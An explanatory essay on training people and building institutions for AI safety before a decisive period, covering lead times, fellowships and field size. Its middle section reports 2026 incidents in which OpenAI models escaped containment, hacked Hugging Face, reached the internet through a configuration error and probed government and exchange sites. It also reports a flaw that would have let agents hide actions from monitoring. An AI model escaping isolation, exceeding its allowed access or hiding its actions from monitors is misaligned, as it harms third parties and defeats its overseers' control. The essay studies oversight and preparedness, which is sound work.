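# Building AI Safety Expertise Before the Critical Period

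## What is the idea of preparing AI safety expertise in advance?

Preparing AI safety expertise in advance means training people, founding organisations and building working relationships with governments before the decisions that will call for them. The aim is to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Robert Wiblin gave a short statement of the case in 2015, in 80,000 Hours' *Even if we can’t lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something* (80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice). Wiblin imagined a memo arriving in 2050 with the news that someone will invent smarter-than-human AI within the next five years. A good response would need several things that, in Wiblin's view, take decades to build:

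- experts in the relevant areas of security policy
- the credibility, contacts and worked-out proposals that let someone change policy quickly
- leading researchers in the new technology who can influence its direction
- better relations between states, and controls on the spread of weapons
- better forecasting and decision-making inside governments, intelligence agencies and militaries
- well-run organisations to do all this, with funders who understand them

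Nobody could assemble these in the five years after the memo, so somebody has to start long before it.

Wiblin was answering people who thought it was too early to do anything about technologies that did not yet exist. They wanted to wait until we knew what form the technology would take, what would make it safer and whom to talk to. Wiblin granted much of this. An hour of work probably does become more valuable as the decisive moment gets closer, and hardly anyone in the 1920s could have done anything directly about nuclear weapons policy. But people then could still have trained experts and built institutions. The argument's weakness is that it depends mostly on the word "decades", which Wiblin asserted without measuring anything.

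### What AI safety work is

A safe AI system is one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through deliberate misuse or malfunction. This definition follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts. AI safety includes several kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to make systems act as people intend. Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings to learn why it produced a particular output. Testers measure what a model can do and how it behaves. They also red-team it, which means deliberately attacking it, often by searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

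Governance covers laws, treaties, standards and company rules, along with the people who write and enforce them. Technical and policy work overlap in documents such as the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A regulator who receives a safety case needs someone on staff who can judge its quality.

Much of the technical work happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People in the field often discuss timelines, their estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI able to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress, though forecasters define it differently. A timeline is best given as a probability distribution, since someone who sees a 20% chance within five years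 and a 50% chance within twenty will plan differently from someone who just names a year.

The interest in timing rests on the claim that the present age is the most dangerous and decisive period humanity will face, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called "the hinge of history". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* connects that idea to the significant probability that, within decades, humanity will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

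### Capacity building and direct work

Direct work is research, testing, policy drafting or advocacy that aims to reduce AI risk now. Capacity building is work that increases what people can do later, such as training, recruiting and starting organisations. Capacity includes the people and organisations, as well as their relationships, tools and plans.

The usual argument for capacity building is that it multiplies a person's contribution. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) compares spending a little time on direct work with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for life. In this comparison, the friend's career nearly doubles the person's own lifetime contribution. Bergal notes that the result depends on how good the person's own work would have been and how easily such friends change careers. Bergal is an advocate who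 works on the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave away over $150 million in 2025.

A single piece of research can fall under both headings. In early 2023 Marius Hobbhahn paused a PhD to do research at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Hobbhahn came to think that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while holding other aims, and that nobody was building tests for it. Hobbhahn's experiments were direct work on that problem. They also produced a research agenda and a group of colleagues, which led to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

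### The argument

Stated as premises, the case for preparing in advance runs like this:

1. Influence over AI is greatest in a critical period, a stretch of time in which decisions have the most lasting effect and informed people have the most say in them.
2. Some of the capacity useful in that period has a lead time (the time between starting to build it and being able to use it) longer than the warning time (the time between clear notice that the period is coming and the decisions themselves).
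3. That capacity will still fit the problem when the period comes.

Therefore people must build some of it before the need is clear.

If a specialist takes ten years to train and the warning comes five years before they are needed, training has to begin five years before the warning. In general, with lead time L and warning time W, work must start at least L − W before the warning. Where L is shorter than W, this gives no reason to start before the warning, and waiting may be the better plan. So the argument applies only to the slow items on a list like Wiblin's. Since nobody knows W beforehand, a cautious planner also has to allow for a very short W.

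In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a newer version of the argument. They think that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the years since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would not learn any faster, treaties might still take years to negotiate, and terms of office would still last years. Officials who did not already know the background would have little chance to learn it.

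Preparation also has some appeal for governments that are unsure whether to act. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who move too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Training a model tester or drafting a law for later use does not commit anyone to a particular rule. But it does take money and years of people's careers, and the three premises don't address whether those would do more good elsewhere.

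### When work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made that comparison for existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. He described five effects. Nearsightedness favours waiting, because nobody can see a distant threat clearly, and ten years of early research may go into the wrong risk or into something others would have done anyway. The other four favour an early start. Course setting means working out what to aim at, and corrections are more useful the sooner they are made. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation run better, brings benefits in every later year. Growth compounds, and Ord thought that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Serial depth means that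 some things must be done in order, as builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so adding many people late cannot make up for lost years. Ord was least sure of this last effect and noted that examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that flexible resources such as money, influence and committed people should come first and most specialised research later. Ord guessed that research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while effort put into growth might be worth ten times as much. Ord also left room for some early research because it builds capacity by showing whether a risk is credible, earning academic respect and giving a movement something concrete to gather around.

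Nick Bostrom, who directed the same institute, made a similar recommendation for a different reason in "Crunch time", chapter 15 of *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 29* (2015), Bostrom looked for projects that do good across many possible futures and moral views, and in which extra effort makes a large difference. Strategic analysis and capacity building both qualified. Capacity building chiefly meant developing a capable group of supporters, including well-informed donors, who could respond to new information. This case rests on flexibility, so it would hold even if training turned out to be quick. One reader of Grace's summary objected that people should pick whatever has the highest expected value, and that a preference for robust projects makes sense only if we tend to overrate fragile ones.

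Ord's colleague Cotton-Barratt (2015) soon replied to his ordering in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointing out that many people will have the chance to work on AI that comes late, but only those working today can do anything about AI that comes soon. Suppose the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the effort spent on it. One more unit of effort is then worth about 1/x, where x is all the effort the problem will ever receive. If AI comes soon, there is less time to work on the problem, so x is smaller and extra effort is worth more.

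Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that, using estimates from researchers at the institute. By their median answers, the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, present work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and the late case would receive ten times the total effort. Multiplying these (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) gives about 3.3, so extra direct work was worth roughly three times as much when aimed at the early case. A second model assumed that work done now leads to more work later, and under it, work aimed at the late case was worth about 50% more. Only five to eight people supplied each number, and their answers varied so much that using a different person's estimates could reverse the result. Still, the models support continuing some direct work while capacity grows, and they make it hard to defend ignoring either case.

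### Where critics part from the argument

Some critics doubt that our own time matters most. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argued against Parfit's claim and tied the question to whether altruists should try to do good now or invest their resources. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill's definition of an influential time was ambiguous and criticised both arguments built on it. The dispute only partly weakens the case for advance preparation. If the decisive period is far off, there is reason to save and build for longer, although training particular people for it would make little sense.

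People who want to act at once have a better objection to expecting a single critical period later. Some chances to influence AI close early, and anyone still in training at that point will miss them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to autonomous weapons, where states are setting norms now, and to outer space, where they expect major new agreements by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has stood for nearly 60 years.

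Others dispute how long it takes to build expertise. In a comment on her own essay, Bergal wrote that newcomers, even some university students, often do useful work within a year, far less than the decades Wiblin describes. The two may be talking about different roles, since a good programmer can become a useful junior researcher far sooner than anyone becomes an adviser whom ministers trust. A related view relies on mobilisation, the rapid redirection of people and money once a crisis has begun. This view requires only that training be quick enough under pressure, even if it is usually slow.

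Others deny that expertise built early will fit the eventual problem. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared preventing AI from "turning evil" to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Ng said the problem might become real in hundreds of years, but nobody could work on it productively yet. A reader of Grace's summary found this somewhat reasonable for technical research but saw a flaw in the comparison. People would easily notice overpopulation on Mars, whereas they might miss the moment when safety research becomes possible, and that moment might come too late to use the results. This objection concerns how much warning there would be, and it leaves Ng's doubt about early technical work largely unanswered.

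In a later form of the doubt about fit, one commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of those who start on AI safety in the following year will always lag behind the best AI systems in research ability. Another replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that more comes from helping people understand what is at stake. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a broader version, in which people leave every problem except alignment to a later, well-behaved superintelligence. They accept this for some tasks, such as manual searches for new drugs, where spending more has limited value if AI will soon do the searching far better. They reject it for problems that arise before AI can help with them, and for problems whose remedies, such as treaties, are slow for human reasons.

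A last group of critics could accept all three premises and still think the effort misplaced, because they see no shortage of expertise. *Best practices already exist* (2026) argues that the shortage is of political will and urges computer scientists to move into advocacy, which it says takes less proficiency than people assume. If so, people can learn to provide the scarcest kind of help quickly, and years of technical training are a poor way to prepare them, though new advocates would still lack the credibility and contacts on Wiblin's list.

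## What does the needed capacity consist of, and how much of it exists?

Wiblin's 2015 list consisted mostly of experts, their contacts and their proposals. At the time, nobody had seen an emergency at an AI company. OpenAI had two in 2026, and they give a more concrete idea of what capacity has to include. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, another research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days.

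### The people

Technical researchers work out why a model misbehaved and whether different training would stop it. Security staff cannot do this work, because a stronger barrier contains a model without changing what it tries to do. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the model involved in September and planned a new run with better alignment, which required someone to know what to change. But this research is not yet good enough to make barriers unnecessary. OpenAI described its safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a detailed summary in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training, so it depends mainly on isolating and monitoring models.

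Security specialists build those barriers. After a breach, they find out how the model got through, close the gap and trace what it touched. Most alignment researchers have no training in this. But security is a much larger profession than AI safety, and a company can hire some specialists at short notice, as OpenAI did in July when it took on the security company CrowdStrike as an outside adviser.

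In an emergency, evaluators check whether the safeguards around a model hold, which they can do far better with access to unreleased models and internal systems. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, had such access in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that would have let AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser, hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Transluce, a research firm working from the outside, could establish much less. In September it reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no evidence of any impact (Condon,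 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Transluce had the skill to spot the traces, but it could not establish whose agents they were without records that only OpenAI held.

A government also needs officials who understand AI well enough to judge what a warning means for the public. OpenAI warned several federal agencies about what its agents had done on the agencies' sites over the summer. The agencies then had to establish whether the agents had reached private data, and the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the agents had not. Officials need the same understanding when the government acts first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages, customer by customer, because of security concerns.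 An official who cannot assess such a model has to take the company's word for which customers are safe. The company's experts can explain the technology, but they work for the company that the official is supposed to check. Officials are also more useful if they already know the people who will call them in an emergency.

Managers and operations staff decide who is on duty and who may stop a run, and they keep the records investigators will need. In September, a person at OpenAI acknowledged the alarm within minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. More researchers might not have shortened that delay. Experienced managers are also among the hardest people for AI safety organisations to recruit.

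### Powers, computing, plans and money

Outside experts cannot make a company hand over documents unless a law gives them that power. In California, the relevant law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can then verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, attributes this division of labour to the fact that companies hold much of the technical expertise. The state therefore needs enough experts of its own to check the companies' claims. The law also has to cover the events that matter. California said the July breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

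Computing resources matter because AI systems now do more than people can follow by hand. OpenAI said in its November document that it had used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Only other AI systems can watch that many agents, and running those monitoring systems takes computing power. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A university or public body that wanted to check OpenAI's work at the same scale would need large computing resources of its own or permission to use OpenAI's.

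A prepared plan settles who may stop what, whom they must tell and what must be true before work resumes. Talented people cannot easily improvise this during an incident, because several teams or organisations have to follow the same plan. Exercises show whether the plan works. OpenAI had an automatic shutdown in September, but it failed when it was needed. The company has since built what it calls the Control Room, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the Control Room itself fails, research jobs using frontier models stop.

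Draft laws are also prepared plans. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans in response to alarm over the incidents. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. The bill's text was already available when he wanted something quickly. This is probably the clearest success so far for preparing proposals in advance, though only a partial one, since only the narrower law was in force during the July breach.

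In an emergency, money has to be available fast to be useful. An evaluator asked to check a model this week cannot wait months for a grant, and taking the fee from the company being evaluated makes the result harder to trust. Coefficient Giving's grants would help here only if some of the money could go out within days. Even fast funding cannot make up for a shortage of trained people or a company's refusal to give access.

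### The pause of September 2026, step by step

OpenAI had already tightened its controls once. After the July breach it stopped some training for two weeks, and on 18 August it announced better isolation and monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold (reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward). The September incident tested these improvements, and it unfolded as follows:

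- **16 September.** OpenAI disclosed six earlier safety incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.
- **20 September.** A research model that was working on a search task used a configuration error to reach the internet and contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed. Somebody stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after that.
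- **20 September to 1 October.** OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and also stopped running them with tools. It looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. Teams of its own agents then tried to break out, and found further flaws that nobody had known about.
- **25 September.** OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and announced the pause.
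- **28 September.** While the pause was still on, OpenAI published guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs.
- **1 October.** Training resumed. OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

Almost all of this comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in looking careful. But the company also admitted that the shutdown had failed, which makes the rest of the timeline easier to believe.

OpenAI noticed the problem in fifteen minutes, compared with two weeks in July, which is a large improvement even allowing for the different nature of the two events. In the July case, an internal service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and staff began treating this as a security incident the next day. But the company discovered the agents that were attacking Hugging Face only on 20 July, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Outside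 the company, Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and Kahn judged it unclear whether OpenAI's report covered everything that had gone wrong. Affected organisations can be much slower to learn what happened. In June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government site for health insurance statistics, and the authorities there received notice only in September.

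The decision to stop belonged to OpenAI. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025 and which the company was rewriting in August 2026, describes its standing process for such decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The committee provides some independence from management, but it is still part of OpenAI, and no public official has a role in the process.

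OpenAI also ran the investigation. It had involved outsiders more in July, when CrowdStrike advised on the inquiry and METR and Redwood Research each produced its own report. The July inquiry shows that outside investigators exist and can work on a real incident, though they depended on OpenAI choosing to let them in.

Informing the government was less systematic. OpenAI's September warnings to federal agencies concerned separate incidents from the summer, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. SB 53 probably did not require a report of the 20 September incident. If the July breach, in which hundreds of agents took part in an attack on another company, fell below the reporting threshold, one model's contact with a chatbot probably did too. An official who wanted to know how often such incidents happen would therefore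 depend on what OpenAI chose to publish.

OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided for itself when it had met them. It told reporters it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Tests by its own agents gave it some grounds for confidence, since they found real flaws, including one in a data compression tool that many other companies use. But no outsider had confirmed the repairs. When METR and Redwood Research described the results of their pilot review in October, OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations noted that they had not verified this.

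OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would make future restarts more demanding. They require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with a full safety case as a goal to work towards. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for training as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case is most useful when somebody independent can read it and refuse permission. For a training run inside a company, that reader would need expertise, access and legal power, which different organisations held in September 2026.

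### What preparedness studies ask of governments

Wasil, Smith and colleagues had considered this kind of event two years earlier in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). They asked how well the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to sudden threats from AI. They borrowed methods from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare without knowing exactly what will come or when. They worked through three scenarios. In the first, a powerful system escapes human control. In the second, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. In the third, users get around the safeguards on a public model and use it to help develop biological weapons.

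September's incident was a mild version of the escape scenario. The government took no part in detecting it, and OpenAI managed the response by itself. That worked well enough for a model that had reached a chatbot, but it would be a poor basis for planning against a foreign state stealing a model, where a company needs intelligence that only governments collect, or against biological misuse, where hospitals and health agencies would have to act. A company could also decide not to stop. OpenAI paused voluntarily, and President Trump told reporters that same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

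More recent proposals focus on giving public bodies information and the ability to test AI. Ziosi's report argues that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also raises the practical question of how to triage incident reports. An office with few technical staff could easily miss the important one. California has gone some way in this direction. On 18 November it released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

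OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. It also claims that defenders against hacking have a brief advantage while advanced AI is not yet widely available to attackers. OpenAI will have to follow the rules and has an obvious interest in shaping them, so its account of what governments need deserves some caution. But it agrees with the Carnegie report that public evaluators are needed, and the events of September support both documents on this point.

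Existing rules give governments a limited starting point. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the requirements of California's act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act. A regulator with expert staff can compare such documents with a company's conduct.

### How many people there are

The best-known count of the field, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. (One FTE is one full-time worker or two half-time ones.) Around 600 did technical work and 500 did other work, such as governance and advocacy. McAleese listed the known organisations, estimated how many people at each worked on safety, and added up the results.

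Commenters thought the total was too low, especially for the frontier labs. Counting organisation by organisation works well for a small non-profit whose staff all do safety research, but badly for a company with thousands of employees, where an outsider has to guess the size of each safety team and decide whether to include, for example, an engineer who builds monitoring tools. Academics and independent researchers who belong to no safety organisation are also easy to miss. The difficulty of finding everyone makes the growth figure less certain too, since a more thorough search in 2025 would have raised the total even if nobody new had joined the field.

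The field grew from 400 to 1,100 FTEs in three years, or about 40% a year. At that rate it would have passed 1,500 in September 2026. This is a projection, and the summer's incidents may have changed the rate, for instance by leading labs to move engineers into security and monitoring. Even if the true number were twice as high, the field would have about as many people as one medium-sized company.

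Governments employ a small part of this workforce. Figures from 2024 and 2025 give the scale of the three main public bodies, although all of them may have changed since:

| Body | Staff | Money | Hold over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year | Tests models by agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Small; part of a larger standards agency | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, for its predecessor | Tests models by agreement |
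| EU AI Office | More than 125 in all, including lawyers, economists and administrators | Part of the European Commission's budget | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |

The UK institute, which the government built up quickly from 2023, has the most people able to test a model, but it relies on companies for access. The EU office has the strongest legal powers, but many of its staff do not do technical work. The American body is closest to the leading labs and had the least money. A combined staff count would hide these differences, because a spare tester in London gives no technical help to an inspector in Brussels, and British staff cannot use European powers.

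Headcounts have other problems as a measure of the capacity needed in the September pause. McAleese's method would count METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI's alignment researchers. It would probably leave out the person who stopped the run, the engineers who rebuilt the network, CrowdStrike's investigators and the officials who checked their agencies' records, so it understates how many people can help. But it also overstates what the field could do in an emergency, since most of the 1,100 have no access to unreleased models and no authority over anyone who does. It also excludes computing power, tested plans and emergency funds. A planner would learn more by asking how many outside evaluators could start work inside a lab tomorrow, and how many officials could understand their findings by the end of the week.

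A headcount also doesn't show where people have gone. *Trust but Verify* had thirteen writers, and five of them changed jobs after doing the work but before it was published. The five included one who went to Anthropic, two who went to Coefficient Giving, and one who joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports under SB 53. One of the report's advisers had also moved to OpenAI. A count of FTEs would treat all these moves alike, even though a hire by the emergency office makes the state better able to check the labs, while a hire by a lab increases the expertise that the state has to match.

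## How long does it take to train people and grow the field?

When a regulator or lab hires an AI safety expert, that person often comes from another organisation in the field. The supply of experts grows only when new people learn the work, which can take from a few months to most of a decade, depending on the job.

### Lead times by role

| Role | Rough lead time | What they can do by then |
|---|---|---|
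| Career changer with a useful skill | About 3 months | Start a first job or fellowship |
| Fellowship graduate | 3 to 6 months | Carry out a project with a mentor's help |
| Researcher with a new doctorate | 3 to 6 years | Do original research on a narrow subject |
| Independent research leader | Several years, on thin evidence | Choose research questions and supervise others |
| New organisation | About a year to found, several more to mature | Take on work that outsiders rely on |

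The shortest estimate comes from a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours who has spoken with hundreds of people trying to enter the field. The adviser thinks people from many backgrounds can make the move within three months if they are efficient and driven. This is one person's judgement, and it applies to people who already have a skill the field wants. The adviser says others may first need a year or so in a job such as software engineering, communications or congressional staff work.

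Fellowships are short, mentored training programmes. In summer 2026 the MATS fellowship lasted 12 weeks and gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. The Astra Fellowship can take longer. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) describes spending six months there learning to be a fieldbuilder, someone who recruits, trains and connects other people.

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships and found that 11% of the fellows had gone on to do another fellowship. Thirteen people had moved between MATS and SPAR, a remote mentorship programme. Another thirteen had moved between GovAI, which prepares people for work on AI governance, and ERA, a research fellowship. Catherine Brewer spent a summer at ERA and then did the GovAI fellowship before joining Coefficient Giving's governance team.

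A doctorate takes roughly three to six years, depending on the country, and many people in the field don't have one. Among 72 alumni who answered a MATS survey in 2024, 20% had a PhD, 40% had a master's as their highest degree, and 40% had a bachelor's.

The only evidence on how long it takes to become an independent research leader comes from individual careers. Neel Nanda told Bergal, for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, about finishing a degree at Cambridge in 2020 and then doing three AI safety internships in a year. Nanda called the first internship "kind of useless" for its impact. After the internships, Nanda took a job at Anthropic, with a mentor Nanda describes as fantastic. By 2026 Nanda was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and was choosing fellows through a process that ran parallel to MATS's own (2026). Nanda, who did unusually well, therefore went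 from a first internship to training others in at most six years.

Organisations can start quickly if the founder is ready. Marius Hobbhahn began safety research in 2022 and founded Apollo Research only a year later. But Hobbhahn had been interested in the subject since the first week of university in 2015, and had spent the years between on degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning. METR, founded in 2022, had been operating for four years when OpenAI asked it to help investigate the July breach.

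The short and long estimates mostly measure different abilities. Bergal's finding that newcomers often do useful work in under a year applies to people who join a project somebody else has planned. Bergal made an exception for high-school students, though one reader replied that even they sometimes manage it. Directing others requires what people in the field call research taste, the ability to judge which questions are promising and how large a project should be without constant guidance. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They said a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. If employers often can't detect independence in three months, few people are likely to acquire it in that time.

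The estimates also assume different amounts of prior experience. A software engineer who changes career in three months may bring ten years of experience, which the three months don't include. Governance careers involve delays that a course in AI safety can't shorten. The people MATS interviewed thought that much of the necessary knowledge about how a government works comes only from working in one, and Zurek adds that some public posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

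### What happens to fellowship graduates

The best-documented programme is MATS. Its 2024 survey covered the first four cohorts, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people replied, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The second figure is hard to interpret because "independently" could describe a researcher with a funded agenda or someone who cannot find a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety posts for years.

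The 78% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because only 46% of alumni replied. That response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 said they were doing alignment work. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing it, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. The true share is probably well above 36%, since people have many reasons for ignoring a survey.

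In the same survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research since starting MATS, most commonly as a post on the internet forum LessWrong. Most (78%) said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, and only 10% thought it had brought the work forward by more than six months. A few respondents mentioned drawbacks. One thought they would have learned more engineering by staying in an engineering job, and another came away feeling out of place in the field.

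MATS has since said that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded start-ups in the area that are still active. It ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025, which 123 alumni answered. MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were overrepresented, so the results are best treated as an upper bound on the programme's effect. The survey is more useful for learning what fellows think they gained. They mentioned better research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. A large part of a fellowship's role is therefore to help employers recognise people who are already fairly capable, which helps explain how twelve weeks can be enough.

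Clay's figures cover more programmes, including 118 people from GovAI, though not SPAR or Astra. Clay also found that about 80% were working in AI safety, but calls this only a rough indication, having used AI tools and a quick personal judgement of who counted. The sample was limited to people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and it included some current fellows. About 30 people had taken jobs outside the safety teams at frontier labs.

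We can't tell from these numbers what the fellows would have done otherwise. Programmes pick people who seem likely to succeed, so many of them might have entered the field anyway, perhaps a little later. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. The people near the cut-off were probably much alike, so following both groups for three years would be a fairly cheap way to get a far better estimate of what the programme adds.

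### What the Coefficient Giving surveys can show

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team ran in-depth surveys in 2020 and 2023 to try to measure what led people into the field. Each survey went to a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI labs and policy organisations. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers without any prompting, so they could name a partner or their own curiosity as well as a programme.

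*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that in 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), the effective altruism movement's conferences (12%) and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety (11%). Only six people named MATS, which was still new. The answers mainly reflect what influenced people between 2020 and 2022, and Bergal advises against using them as a guide to what works now.

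Bergal acknowledges two weaknesses. The team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organisations, so the sample probably overrepresented people those organisations had reached. Respondents also knew that their answers were going to Coefficient Giving, which may have made them think of its grantees. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the results.

Coefficient Giving's size also makes its effect on the field harder to judge. Zurek estimates that it provides well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. A funder that pays for most of the routes into a field will find that most people came in by one of them, whether or not those routes made much difference.

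The surveys are also weak evidence about cause because they include only people who entered the field or were close to it. Many students may have attended the same university groups and gone into other careers, and the surveys would have missed them. The surveys also can't show what a respondent would have done without the group. If a student would have read the same arguments in a book six months later, the group gained the field six months of work rather than a whole career. Brewer guessed that friends at Oxford had sped things up by about half a year. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, said of Harvard's AI safety group that without it "I would have just been more depressed and confused about what I should do".

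The surveys support the more modest claim that people who do this work often remember a group, a conference or a conversation as important. They also suggest that the path into the field begins long before the first job, since most of the top answers are things people encounter as students. Nanda first came across the field's ideas at 14. A university group that starts today may reach some of its members years before they can do useful work.

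### The shortage of supervisors

The field has plenty of beginners. Zurek expects technical research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field in September 2025. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with an 80% retention rate, which describes people who entered when the classes were far smaller. If the field kept growing at 40% a year, it would add about 440 full-time posts to the 1,100 McAleese counted, or one new post for every five graduates. Some graduates do two fellowships, others return to a degree, and McAleese's count was probably too low. Even so, the field will have to grow much faster than it has so far for four in five of the 2026 graduates to find work in AI safety.

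The interviews by MATS explain why organisations don't hire more of these graduates. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well, so organisations without spare supervisors look for people who need almost no supervision. To reduce risk, they also prefer candidates who have worked directly with someone they trust over those with good degrees or publications. Fellowships are therefore valuable as long trials, but many capable people are stuck because nobody has time to teach them. Money doesn't remove the limit on supervision, though at a few large organisations the obstacle was an internal cap on headcount.

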